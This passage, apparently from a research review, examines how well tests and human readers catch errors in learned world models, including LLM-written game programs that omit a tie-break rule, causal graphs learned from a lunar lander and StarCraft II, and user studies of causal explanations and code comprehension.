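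Random players tend to lose a general long before move 100, and the tie-break decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5 percent). Competent players guard their generals, and Aguilar Martín estimates that the tie-break decides about half of their games. That estimate looks high, because in two of the paper's measurements only 43 and 28 percent of competent players' games reached move 100. In both measurements, though, their games reached move 100 several times as often as random games did.

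A program without the tie-break can pass the test with 100 percent transition accuracy. It is also correct on at least 98 percent of the positions its planner visits, because few of those are at move 100 with unequal pieces. To measure the effect of this omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a copy of the game by hand without the tie-break, so that no other mistake could affect the results. A planner using this copy played 2,400 games against the same planner with the correct rules. Another 2,400 games between two planners with the correct rules served as a baseline. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner without the tie-break had a win rate of 0.404, compared with 0.495 in the baseline. The difference of 0.091 is the "play cost" of the missing rule, with a 95 percent interval of 0.065 to 0.117 across 20 batches of games.

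Programs that the language model wrote did worse. It wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tie-break, and nine passed the test. Those nine had a win rate of 0.345, presumably because they contained other faults too. All nine were tested on samples of random games where the tie-break decided no game. Half of the 20 samples were like this, and every program tested on the other half failed.

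### The chance of missing a rule

If one random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, it fails to trigger it with probability 1 − *r*, and *N* independent games all fail to trigger it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the play cost to get the expected harm from a test of *N* games:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-\text{rarity})^N$$

"Rarity" is an awkward name for *r*, since a rarer rule has a lower rarity. For the tie-break, with a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5 percent, the formula gives these values:

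| Random games in the test | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 0.071 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

It takes 182 games to bring the chance of missing the rule below 1 percent. For a rule that comes up in one random game in a thousand, it takes about 4,600. These must be new games, because running the program on the same 40 games after every correction doesn't lower the chance of a miss.

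Danger is an average taken before the test is run. Once a program without the tie-break has passed, its planner loses the full 0.091, however small the danger was. The formula also assumes that programs that fail are discarded, but WorldCoder doesn't always discard them.

The chance that the tests miss the error can be calculated, but the loss in playing performance was measured in one game with one planner. Aguilar Martín proves that this loss is at most the probability that the planner's search ever queries the program about a position where the program is wrong. Until that happens, the faulty and correct programs return the same outputs, so the games played with them are identical.

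The formula is also hard to use in practice. Someone has to know a rule already to estimate how rarely it matters and how much missing it hurts play, and that person could just add the rule to the program. A cruder bound covers unknown rules. If a program is finished before anyone draws the test games and it then passes all *N* of them, we can be 95 percent confident that its errors show up in no more than about 3/*N* of random games. Passing forty games therefore rules out only errors that show up in more than about 7.5 percent of random games, which is three times the rate of the tie-break.

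### More examples did not recover the rule

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games in which the tie-break matters, but none of them worked. After 12 rounds of correction with 54 real transitions that depended on the tie-break, the program still lacked it. In a larger run, the system drew up to 200 new random games for each round of correction, so the tie-break came up repeatedly, but none of the 120 resulting programs contained it. A set of 120 positions constructed by hand made matters worse, because the larger of two language models overcorrected to fit them and its program got almost every transition wrong.

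Part of this was due to a fault in the experiment. The error messages stopped after 200 characters and left out the correct values, so the language model had hardly ever seen what the result should have been. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts, in which the messages showed the model that a position it had scored as a draw was a win. All 12 programs still lacked the tie-break rule, though nine had everything else right. When the written rules included the tie-break, the model's first draft contained it.

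The rules in the prompt made move 100 a draw, the examples contradicted them, and the model followed the rules. This is narrower than Aguilar Martín's conclusion that the language models translate rules and do not infer them. In a small side experiment, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatched positions and decided that its draw "already matched the specification". An engineer with a clear specification and a few odd test results might well do the same.

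OPINE-World's results on unfamiliar games suggest that language models sometimes learn a rule from play alone. Lehrach and colleagues' program for Bargaining, in which two players divide a pool of items, ends the game after ten offers with nothing for either side. The "rules" given to Gemini were general advice on haggling and did not mention this limit. Gemini may have remembered it, since code for Bargaining is public, but the limit would also have appeared in the recorded games. If the pool has one item of the first kind and two of each other kind, a player has 18 possible offers and one way to agree, so about 61 percent of random games run out of offers. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which extends the danger formula to worlds with continuous variables, reports that GPT-5 models inferred a missing rule from a handful of transitions. However, those worlds had only one dimension,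 and the other two families of models failed to infer the rule.

### Beacon, and what the test never checks

Aguilar Martín also built a game, Beacon, to show how bad a program can be and still pass its tests. Each player has a secret number, 0 or 1. On every turn, the player chooses between two moves. The player's own number determines which move is safe, and the other loses immediately. If both players survive eight turns each, they guess each other's number, which any of the opponent's moves reveals. If both guess correctly, the game is a draw.

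A program for a game with hidden information also needs a function that infers from a player's observations what the hidden facts could be. Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that is correct until the final round, where it swaps 0 and 1. Two random players both survive to that round once in 65,536 games on average. In a test of 2,000 random games, the function made no errors in 8,156 checks. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against a player using the correct version, whereas two players using the correct version always draw.

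Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners exposed the bug, with four errors in 8,190 checks. Competent games also exposed the missing tie-break in the chess variant. However, these games were generated using the true game's code, which a person modelling an unknown environment doesn't have. WorldCoder gets a substitute from its own play, because it collects evidence wherever its planner goes, but Lehrach and colleagues' system finalizes its program before it plays any opponent.

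A transition test would miss some mistakes no matter how large it was. Aguilar Martín used a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, but left that rule out of the instructions. The resulting program scored 100 percent on transitions but gave the players the right view of the board only 2 percent of the time. The test compares the complete states before and after each move, and those states don't include what each player can see.

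### What a reader could find

A person reading Beacon's code would have a fair chance of catching the fault, because a line that swaps the answer in the final round looks strange even to someone who has never heard of the game. The missing tie-break is different. Here is a sketch of the scoring function without it, written for illustration:

```python
def returns(state):
    if state["general_2_captured"]:
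        return [1, -1]
    if state["general_1_captured"]:
        return [-1, 1]
    return [0, 0]    # move limit reached
```

The line looks normal, since many games of this kind end in a draw at a move limit, and it does exactly what the language model was instructed to write. The program and the instructions lack the same rule, so a reader who compares them will find that they agree. Having a rulebook therefore helps only to the extent that the rulebook is complete.

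Checking which lines the test had run would not help much either. Random games reach move 100 about 5 percent of the time, and in roughly half of those the two sides have equal numbers of pieces, so a draw is correct. On these figures, about two thirds of the 40-game samples that miss the tie-break contain at least one such draw. In those samples, the last line would have run, returned the right answer and counted as tested.

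But someone who knows the tie-break could spot the problem in the last line within seconds, while random testing needs 182 games to be reasonably sure of finding it. Even someone who doesn't know the tie-break could see that the program calls every unfinished game a draw, and ask the game's designer whether that is right. A trained network with the same fault has no line of code that a reader could question in this way.

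That argument is about what readers could do, and Aguilar Martín did not test it on people. The paper does record, from inspecting the code, whether each repaired program contained the tie-break. But that meant checking for a branch already known to be missing, which is much easier than noticing that something is absent.

### Valid programs with the wrong structure

Aguilar Martín chose the chess variant to show what one omission can do. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often language models' programs differ from what a person would have written. The researchers gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of nine simple games and had each turn every description into a world model three times. Of the 135 world models, 134 passed an audit of whether they ran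 and were internally consistent, for example whether their probabilities added up to 1. Only 28 had the same structure as the reference model the researchers wrote for that game.

For the comparison, Djaffal and colleagues match up players, states and actions so that different names don't count as differences, and follow both models for three steps from the start. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference also has. F1 combines them:

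$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

Suppose a reference has 10 transitions and a generated model has 40, and they share 8. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2, and F1 is 0.32. The ordinary average of coverage and precision would be 0.5, but F1 stays close to the lower one, so a model can't score well by including everything. The 134 valid models had a mean F1 of 0.366 and a median of 0.178.

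The language models mostly went wrong by adding things. Claude Opus 5 passed the audit every time but had the lowest mean F1, 0.171, because its game models were so elaborate. In one game, the reference has two levels of bid and the instructions rule out inventing others, but Claude's version allowed four levels and had 101 states.

A reasonable model can score low, because the same situation can be modelled in several ways. For example, one person may treat "both players have bid" as a single state, while another may split it by who bid first. All five language models scored badly on some games, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that the description left room for choice. Three of the ten handwritten models they tested scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which they attribute to differences in detail rather than errors. The 28 exact matches are therefore a lower bound on the number of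 acceptable models. But this doesn't justify the invented bids, which contradict the instructions and give the players strategies that the real game lacks. Djaffal and colleagues did not run a planner on the models, so the results don't show how much any of this matters in play.

A reader can at least see invented bids and question them. On nine open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models instead left out most of what belonged. Their coverage was between 0.21 and 0.38, although most of what they wrote was correct, with precision between 0.77 and 0.86. The references for these situations are less firm, because the researchers derived them from lists of criteria instead of writing full models. The researchers have also designed a study in which people use only the description to mark what a model must include and what it must not, but they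 have not yet run it.

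## A causal graph learned from a lunar lander and from StarCraft II

The missing tie-break was hard to spot because nothing in a program marks where a rule is absent. In a causal graph, a reader can list every possible arrow between variables and check whether each absent one should be there. With six variables and one action, there are 7 × 6 = 42 possible arrows. Yu and colleagues learned such graphs from a simulated lunar lander and a small StarCraft II game, and the StarCraft graph lacked an arrow that any player would expect.

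### The equations behind the arrows

A structural causal model consists of two sets of variables and a set of equations. The exogenous variables come from outside, and the model doesn't explain them. It does explain the endogenous variables, with one structural equation for each:

$$v_j \sim f^j(\mathrm{PA}(v_j))$$

PA(*v*ⱼ) stands for the "parents" of *v*ⱼ, the variables that directly affect it. The function *f*ʲ takes their values and returns a probability distribution for *v*ⱼ. The graph follows from the equations, because each variable receives one arrow from each of its parents. In a world model, the exogenous variables are the present state and the action, and the endogenous variables describe what comes next. One equation for the vacuum world is:

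```
next clean1 = clean1 or (action is Suck and position is 1)
```

Its three parents account for the three arrows that point to next clean1.

A structural equation has to remain true when somebody deliberately changes a variable. A falling barometer helps to predict rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause any. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) explains that a prediction based on an action has this causal meaning when either the agent chose its actions at random or the state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and the result. Suppose the robot does most of its sucking in the morning, when a person also sweeps cell 2, and nobody records the time of day. A model fitted to this record would predict that sucking in cell 1 helps to clean cell 2.

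### From recorded play to a chain of causes

Yu and colleagues first split the state into variables by hand. The lander has seven: its horizontal and vertical positions and velocities, its angle, how fast it rotates, and whether its legs touch the ground. The actions are two throttle settings, and the model also predicts three outcomes: the fuel cost, whether the lander crashed and whether it is at rest. In the StarCraft game, Build-Marine, the player has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The researchers kept six of the hundreds of variables that the game's interface supplies: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available and the game time. The action is the choice of what to build, if anything.

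The system then decides where the arrows go. It draws one from an input *u*ᵢ to a predicted variable *v*ⱼ if

$$u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

that is, if *v*ⱼ still depends on *u*ᵢ with all the other inputs held fixed, as in the vacuum example. The lander needs 9 × 10 = 90 of these conditional independence tests. Without fixing the other inputs, the system would draw many false arrows, because variables with a shared history tend to rise and fall together. In Build-Marine, for example, the number of depots grows as the clock runs, although the clock doesn't build anything. The direction of an arrow is never in doubt, since it always runs from one moment to the next. Yu and colleagues prove that ideal tests would find exactly the true parents, provided that the predicted variables don't affect one another within a step and that no effects cancel out exactly.

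Each predicted variable has its own small neural network, which receives only that variable's parents. The network turns each parent into a vector, takes a weighted sum of the vectors, and converts the sum into a distribution. The weight of each state variable depends on the action:

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1+\sum_{i'}\exp(k_{i'} \cdot q^j)}$$

Here *k*ᵢ is a learned vector for state variable *i*, *q*ʲ is a vector that the network computes from the action, and the sum is over the parents that are state variables. These "attention weights" indicate which arrows matter under a given action. In the vacuum world, for instance, position is a parent of next clean1, but it makes no difference under the action Left, so a well-trained network should give it almost no weight. An explanation leaves out arrows whose weight is below a threshold.

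To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps using the model and the agent's policy. It lines up one copy of the graph per step and searches for paths that lead to a reward. On the lander, the engines first change the velocities, which then change the angle and the distance to the landing site. In Build-Marine, a four-step chain explains why the agent builds supply depots. The game requires a depot before any barracks, barracks produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. A template turns the chain into English. In the short version, the reason is that the number of marines will rise from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. The template comes from Prashan Madumal and colleagues, who tested causal explanations of StarCraft II on 120 people, using a graph drawn by experts.

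### Checking the arrows against known rules

The full causal graph of StarCraft is unknown, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five variables and four actions to test their method's accuracy. Two of the variables rise over time without affecting each other, so a network can wrongly connect them. The full method recovered the dependencies under each action with 99.3 percent accuracy. Learning a separate graph for each action scored 97.0 percent, because each graph was learned from only part of the data. Using attention weights without causal discovery scored 90.0 percent.

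The last figure is less impressive than it looks. With five variables, five next values and four actions, there are 100 possible arrows, and the environment's equations contain only 26. If the score counts every possible arrow, a method that drew none would score 74 percent.

In Build-Marine, such errors affect the explanation. Without causal discovery, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots. Yu and colleagues write that a reader would take this to mean that after the agent builds depots, there will be four depots because the game time is 140. In the discovered graph, game time affects only its own value at the next step.

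### Fewer arrows, less accuracy

The tests need a threshold, η, which determines how readily the system draws an arrow. The paper contradicts itself about which way this works. One sentence associates a smaller η with a sparser graph, and two sentences later a smaller η makes the graph denser. The proof in its appendix settles the matter: lowering η can only remove parents, so a smaller threshold gives a sparser graph. The proof also shows what this costs. If PA¹ is the set of parents found with a smaller threshold, PA² the set found with a larger one and PA* the true set, then

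$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(f(\mathrm{PA}^*)\,\|\,f(\mathrm{PA}^1)\big)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(f(\mathrm{PA}^*)\,\|\,f(\mathrm{PA}^2)\big)\right]$$

where *D*ₖₗ measures how far a prediction is from the one that the true parents would give. For example, suppose that cell 1 is dirty half the times the robot sucks there. With the arrow from clean1 to reward, the model can predict the reward with certainty. Without it, the best available prediction is a 50 percent chance of a reward, which costs one bit of information each time. Dropping a false arrow costs nothing.

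The theorem assumes perfectly trained networks. With limited data, extra inputs can do harm, because a network may pick up coincidences from them.

Yu and colleagues trained agents with their sparse causal model and, for comparison, with two dense models, in which every input can affect every output. The learning curves were very close in all four tasks, so the sparse graphs reduced performance little, if at all. Compared with training without a world model, the causal model sped up learning in a pole-balancing task and one version of the lander, and led to higher scores in Build-Marine. In the other version of the lander, scores were similar with and without a model.

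But the printed lander graph came from a separate model, fitted after the training that produced these curves. That model used 150,000 samples from a trained agent and a threshold of 0.05. During training, the threshold for the same version of the lander was 0.4, which would give at least as many arrows on the same data. The curves therefore don't show how well an agent would learn from the printed graph. For Build-Marine, both thresholds were 0.15, and the printed graph is the one that training produced.

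### The missing arrow from workers to money

Workers in StarCraft collect minerals, so more workers normally mean more income, but the learned graph has no arrow from the number of workers to the next amount of money. Yu and colleagues say the arrow is missing because the data came from the agent's own play during training, and the agent hadn't explored building more workers enough to reveal the effect. The test can detect the effect only if the number of workers varies while the other inputs stay roughly the same.

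This is the graph's best result for a reader who knows the game. Such a reader can see the gap within seconds and learn something about the agent that its score doesn't show.

The graph is misleading for a reader who doesn't know the game, because a missing arrow can mean either that one variable has no effect on another or that the data don't show the effect. Yu and colleagues seem to confuse the two in the lander graph, where no arrow points to the variable for whether the lander is at rest. They first say that the policy gave too few opportunities to reveal the causes, then conclude that resting isn't an important consideration for the agent. But the missing arrows reflect the data rather than the agent's priorities, and the task rewards the lander for coming to rest.

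They also didn't test their explanation for the missing worker arrow, which would have meant making an agent build more workers and running the tests again. If they are right, the arrow may stay missing, because the agent learns from simulated play in which extra workers bring in no extra money. It therefore has little reason to build them, and may never collect the data that would restore the arrow.

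Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, which appeared in October 2026 ahead of a conference the next year, calculate how much experimenting is enough. Suppose that there are *N* opportunities to test each arrow, that the agent takes the relevant action with probability at least *q*, and that it then detects the effect with probability at least *r*. The chance of missing at least one of |*E*| true arrows is at most

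$$|E|\,e^{-Nqr}$$

With 10 true arrows, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this bound falls below 5 percent after 106 opportunities. If the agent takes the action once in a thousand opportunities, it needs about 10,600. If it never takes the action, more data of the same kind won't help, just as more random games won't reveal a rule that random players never trigger. The bound doesn't cover false arrows, and Song and Cai's system accepts an arrow after a single positive trial.

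An agent can also look for missing arrows on purpose. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, reward their agent for visiting states where the graph is uncertain. Each possible arrow has an estimated probability, and the reward is the total entropy of these estimates. An arrow at 50 percent contributes one bit, while an arrow at either 1 or 99 percent contributes only 0.08. If the model had wrongly assigned a probability near zero to the arrow from workers to money, this reward would give the agent almost no reason to check it.

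### What the arrows leave out

The arrows in the Build-Marine graph show which variables a prediction depends on but not how they affect it, so a reader can't work out the prediction from the graph. For example, the price of a barracks is somewhere in a network's weights, whereas in a program it would be written in a line of code.

The networks also make the graph harder to correct. Adding the arrow from workers to money is easy, but the network for money then has to learn how much a worker earns, and the existing data contain little evidence of that. Retraining it might also change the other networks' predictions, because the networks share the components that turn inputs into vectors. Yu and colleagues don't report trying such a correction.

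A single graph also can't show that an arrow matters only in some situations. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. Yu and colleagues' attention weights vary with the action but not with the state, so they can't represent this. Zhao and colleagues' system sorts states into groups and learns a graph for each group. They tested it on a simulated chemistry task, using states that differed from the training data and had noise in some variables. Its predictions were right 50 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 46 percent for two methods that learn a single graph and 24 to 32 percent for a dense network. So on unfamiliar data, fewer arrows can improve accuracy. An earlier method that also learns several graphs reached 48 to 58 percent, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from using several graphs rather than from the agent's curiosity.

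A network assigns each state to one of these groups, but the groups have no labels, so a reader has to work out that a particular group means "locked". When the researchers allowed four groups in a world that needed only two, some of the learned graphs were nearly identical.

### Finding the variables in images

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ready-made variables is a weakness. Researchers have since tried to learn causal graphs from images, but people still supply much of the information about the variables.

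Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a layer to existing neural world models that organises their internal numbers into a causal graph. One test uses three bodies moving under gravity. The researchers change part of the state, such as a body's position, and the model has to pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. In the best case, the share of correct first choices rose from 11 to 41 percent. Across four kinds of environment and eight base models, the layer improved this score in 21 of 32 comparisons. But it sometimes did serious damage, as in one chemistry model, where accuracy on unaltered transitions fell from 99.5 to 16 percent.

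The system found its variables from images with help from the simulator's true state, which it used during training to tie its internal numbers to physical quantities. Without this help, accuracy on ordinary transitions in the gravity task fell from 91 to 9 percent.

Kori and Russo's analysis explains why such help is hard to do without. A model's internal numbers can be swapped or rescaled without changing its predictions, as long as the rest of its calculations are adjusted to match. For example, two models of a table with a red and a blue block may store the blocks in opposite places, and the data can't determine which arrangement is right. Separating the objects isn't enough either. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that dividing a state into objects is different from capturing how an intervention changes it.

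Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, give their system the variables' names and labelled training images, so it has to learn only the graph. The images show scenes after everything has settled, so the order of events doesn't show which way the arrows point. For example, a fallen domino and a ringing bell appear together whichever caused the other. In a domino experiment, the system recovered the true graph when it could set variables itself, but left six connections without a direction when it instead got the same number of additional images without interventions. In the wider comparison, its errors ranged from none in two tasks to an average of nine in a task with a spring.

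### A coffee shop in code and arrows

Yu and colleagues assume that the predicted variables don't affect one another within a step. This is often false in a business, where a day's profit depends on that day's customers even when everything about the day before is known. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models such cases by combining code like WorldCoder's with a graph. A language model writes code for the predictable part of the environment, such as paying fixed salaries. For the uncertain part, it proposes a graph based on a written description. A search procedure then changes the arrows, favouring graphs that fit the data, have few arrows and seem plausible to the language model.

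In a simulated coffee shop, the first graph left the milk stock unconnected. The search then found that customer satisfaction increases the number of customers on the same day, which wasn't in the description. It also added a false arrow between the coffee stock and the milk stock. Lymperopoulos and colleagues had a planner run the shop for 50 days with this graph and with three alternatives. Each time, the planner had the true rules for the predictable part.

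| Graph for the uncertain variables | Final budget | Error in predicting money |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA's graph | 9,951 ± 820 | 128.8 |
| No arrows between variables | 4,853 ± 3,689 | 126.1 |
| Search without the language model | 1,670 ± 1,475 | 127.3 |
| Variables in a randomly ordered chain | 988 ± 698 | 133.2 |

The prediction errors are almost the same, but the final budgets differ by up to a factor of ten. As with the missing tie-break, average accuracy didn't distinguish good models from bad ones. A model without arrows, for example, can't represent how satisfaction affects the number of customers, and its planner sometimes went bankrupt.

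The language model's general knowledge might have helped with StarCraft too, since it very probably includes the fact that workers earn money. But it can also bias the graph towards arrows that merely sound plausible. A missing arrow also rules out less in CASSANDRA's graph than in Yu and colleagues' graphs, because CASSANDRA's graph shows only the effects within a day. Each uncertain variable may also depend, through a neural network, on everything that happened the day before.

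### Who can use the graph

An agent given the correct causal graph may not be able to use it. Song and Cai gave language-model agents the true causal graph for household tasks in a text-based environment. The agents completed 57 of 134 tasks, compared with 56 without a world model. Song and Cai's full system, which uses a learned graph to predict the effects of actions, completed about half. In customer-service tasks, agents with the true graph succeeded 45 percent of the time, and 75 percent when the prompt also highlighted the current goal.

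In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested causal graphs on human experts in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. They argue that Yu and colleagues' method of attaching arrows to actions becomes uninformative in games with many units. Attacking units can only attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy's base would always be present, and viewers would learn nothing new from it. CausalXRL instead connects variables chosen by experts, such as the number of barracks on each side. For each pair, it estimates how much changing one variable would alter the other, and keeps the arrow if the estimates consistently point the same way.

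Zhang and colleagues also criticise conditional independence tests as slow. With 14 variables, their method took 0.5 seconds, while two standard algorithms based on such tests took 7 and 21 seconds. But they didn't time Yu and colleagues' method, which needs only one test per pair of variables because the direction of each arrow is already known.

CausalXRL adds its explanations afterwards, since the agents it explains were trained without a world model. Zhang and colleagues say that its graphs describe the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. To check how well the graphs match that behaviour, they used them to predict the agent's actions. In a small version of MicroRTS, the predictions were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a decision tree, but the tree's predictions were better in a pole-balancing task.

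Eight experienced players of strategy games then looked at game states and predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got 8 of 8 answers right with a graph of the situation and 4 of 8 without it, although without it they could still look back at earlier states and see importance scores for each variable. If the graphs had made no difference and the 16 answers were independent, there would be about a 4 percent chance that all four mistakes were in the answers given without a graph. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. It also measured how well people predicted the game rather than the graph's output.

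Even these players needed some help to read the graphs. One was puzzled by a pair of arrows indicating that heavy units reduce the number of ranged units and vice versa. After the experimenter explained, the player understood that the arrows represented a trade-off in what to produce, not a contradiction.

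## A study of 120 people, and other tests of whether readers understand

Eight players are too few to show whether people can understand a causal graph. In an older study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested 120 people. They showed participants an agent playing StarCraft II, gave some of them causal explanations of its actions, and then asked everyone what the agent would do next.

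### Guessing an agent's next move

The graph had nine state variables, and each arrow belonged to one of the agent's four actions. Experts drew the arrows in advance, and the software only fitted the equations. To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from it to the goal and reports the first and last steps. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it compares the present state with one in which the agent would have built them. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and would choose barracks if it had three. The software's answer is that the agent builds a depot because more depots will help it destroy enemy units and buildings.

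Madumal and colleagues recruited the participants online and put 30 in each of four groups. The first group saw only clips of the game. The second also saw "relevant variable" explanations, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The third saw "abstract" causal explanations from the graph described above, and the fourth saw explanations from a more detailed graph that included the game's atomic actions. Participants watched five 15-second clips. Those in the causal groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't done something, and they got an answer in English with the relevant part of the graph.

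Everyone then watched eight new ten-second clips and chose a description of the agent's next action in each. Four clips could be explained by a causal chain from the earlier clips, and four required combining several chains. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, about as much as the group without explanations scored.

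| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 | Mean with "I don't know" counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 8.47 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 10.10 |
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 10.90 |

The last column shows that people chose "I don't know" only about 6 times in 960 answers, so halving its figures gives the number of correct predictions. On average, people predicted about 4.2 of the 8 clips correctly without explanations and 5.5 with the abstract causal ones, a difference of a little more than one clip.

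That gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's table of pairwise comparisons gives a p-value of 0.006 for abstract causal explanations against no explanation, and 0.034 against relevant-variable explanations. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers.) The detailed graph did not differ significantly from no explanation (p = 0.097). It did not differ significantly from the abstract graph either, so the study doesn't show that the extra detail did any harm.

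Participants rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but their ratings of whether they understood were not significantly higher. Their trust in the agent didn't rise significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player.

This is good evidence that causal explanations can help people predict an agent. It is weaker evidence about world models, because an agent's next action also depends on its habits and goals. Someone who notices that the vacuum robot always sucks before it moves may predict it well without knowing whether sucking at a clean floor earns a reward. The software also picked out the relevant arrows for each question, so participants didn't have to find them in the full graph. Because experts supplied the graph, the study can't show what happens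 when an arrow is missing. Yu and colleagues' graph, which has no arrow from workers to money, might have misled the same participants.

### Finding what somebody tampered with

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also tested how well people could predict an agent. Participants predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation, marked anything false or illogical in it, and predicted again. They did better with the paper's explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations that human experts wrote.

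*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people can use a world model to find a fault. The agent made coffee in a modified version of Crafter, using DreamerV3, a system that learns a neural world model from images. The researchers trained a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it. This network can therefore produce an image of how the world should have looked for the agent to choose the right action.

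In each of four scenarios, the researchers moved, removed or blocked an object, and the agent failed or took a roundabout route. Seventy people watched videos and chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to describe what had changed. Random guessing would be right one time in 16. The recipes called for ingredients such as lava, so participants got little help from already knowing how to make coffee. The 37 people who also saw the generated pictures identified the causes significantly better than the 33 who didn't. They also reported less mental effort and, unlike Madumal and colleagues' participants, more trust.

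So people can get something useful out of a neural world model without reading its weights. But the fault was in the environment, and people used the model's predictions as the reference. Someone checking a world model has the opposite task, because the model may be wrong and has to be compared with the environment. Seeing clearly what a faulty model predicts would help only someone who already knew what it should predict.

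### How researchers measure the understanding of code

Researchers have tested readers of code far more often. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 studies that asked people to work out a program's output, 25 that asked them to summarize the code, 13 that asked them to rate how understandable it was, and 9 that asked them to find a bug. Most of the studies record whether the answers are correct, and many also record how long people take.

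Arvan and colleagues tested whether these measures agree, using eight Java methods of about 20 lines each from open-source projects. Five experienced engineers ranked the methods by difficulty, read one another's anonymous reasons, and revised their rankings over three rounds. They disagreed about the order of 13 of the 28 pairs at first, and about 4 by the end. Then 44 students worked through the same methods, which gave 14 measures of difficulty. The study compared these with the engineers' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If 26 pairs are in the same order and 2 are reversed, τ is 0.86.

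| Measure from the students | Agreement with the engineers (τ) |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the code's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Correct answers about syntax | −0.37 |

An output question gives an input and asks what the method returns. A syntax question might ask whether a certain constant appears in a condition, which a person can answer by scanning for the name. Predicting output is the same task as forward simulation, so the best measure in this study also suits world models. The results are also a reason to record time as well as accuracy, since two programs that everyone predicts correctly may take different amounts of work. With just eight methods, though, only the top five measures were statistically significant. Arvan and colleagues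 also didn't test how well bug-finding measures understanding.

People also overestimate their own understanding when they give ratings. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) reuses an earlier dataset in which 63 students and professionals made 444 assessments of Java code. They said they had understood the code in 69.5 percent of cases, but they answered at least half of the questions about it correctly in only 50.2 percent.

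Automatic scores can be computed without testing readers. Courtis and colleagues used such scores when they counted branches and levels of nesting in OPINE-World's programs. But existing metrics correlate poorly with human comprehension, as De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) note in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*. They trained ten kinds of model on 150 pieces of Java code and about 12,500 human measurements. Models that predicted how understandable a single piece was often did no better than guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. Models that predicted which of two pieces people found easier on average, or whether the two were about equal, beat those baselines in 96.8 percent of configurations. Predictions for individual developers were less reliable.

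An automatic score might therefore help someone choose the more readable of two code world models, but it can't show that people will understand the one they choose. Even the comparison is doubtful for larger models, because the two sets of Java code averaged 38 and 10 lines, while OPINE-World's programs are about 1,000 lines long.

### When the reader is a coding agent

Coding agents may soon replace people as the main readers of these programs. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex read an environment's source code and write a program that acts in it. In DoorKey, another MiniGrid level with a key and a locked door, Codex reached the target of 80 percent success after 1,789 steps in the environment, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000.

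To see how much the source code contributed, they repeated 16 tasks, giving Codex only a task description and public documentation. Codex did better with the source code in eight tasks, worse in three and equally well in five. Those five included all four MiniGrid tasks, where Codex succeeded every time with or without it. These are well-known benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra, the language model behind Codex, may have learned their rules in training.

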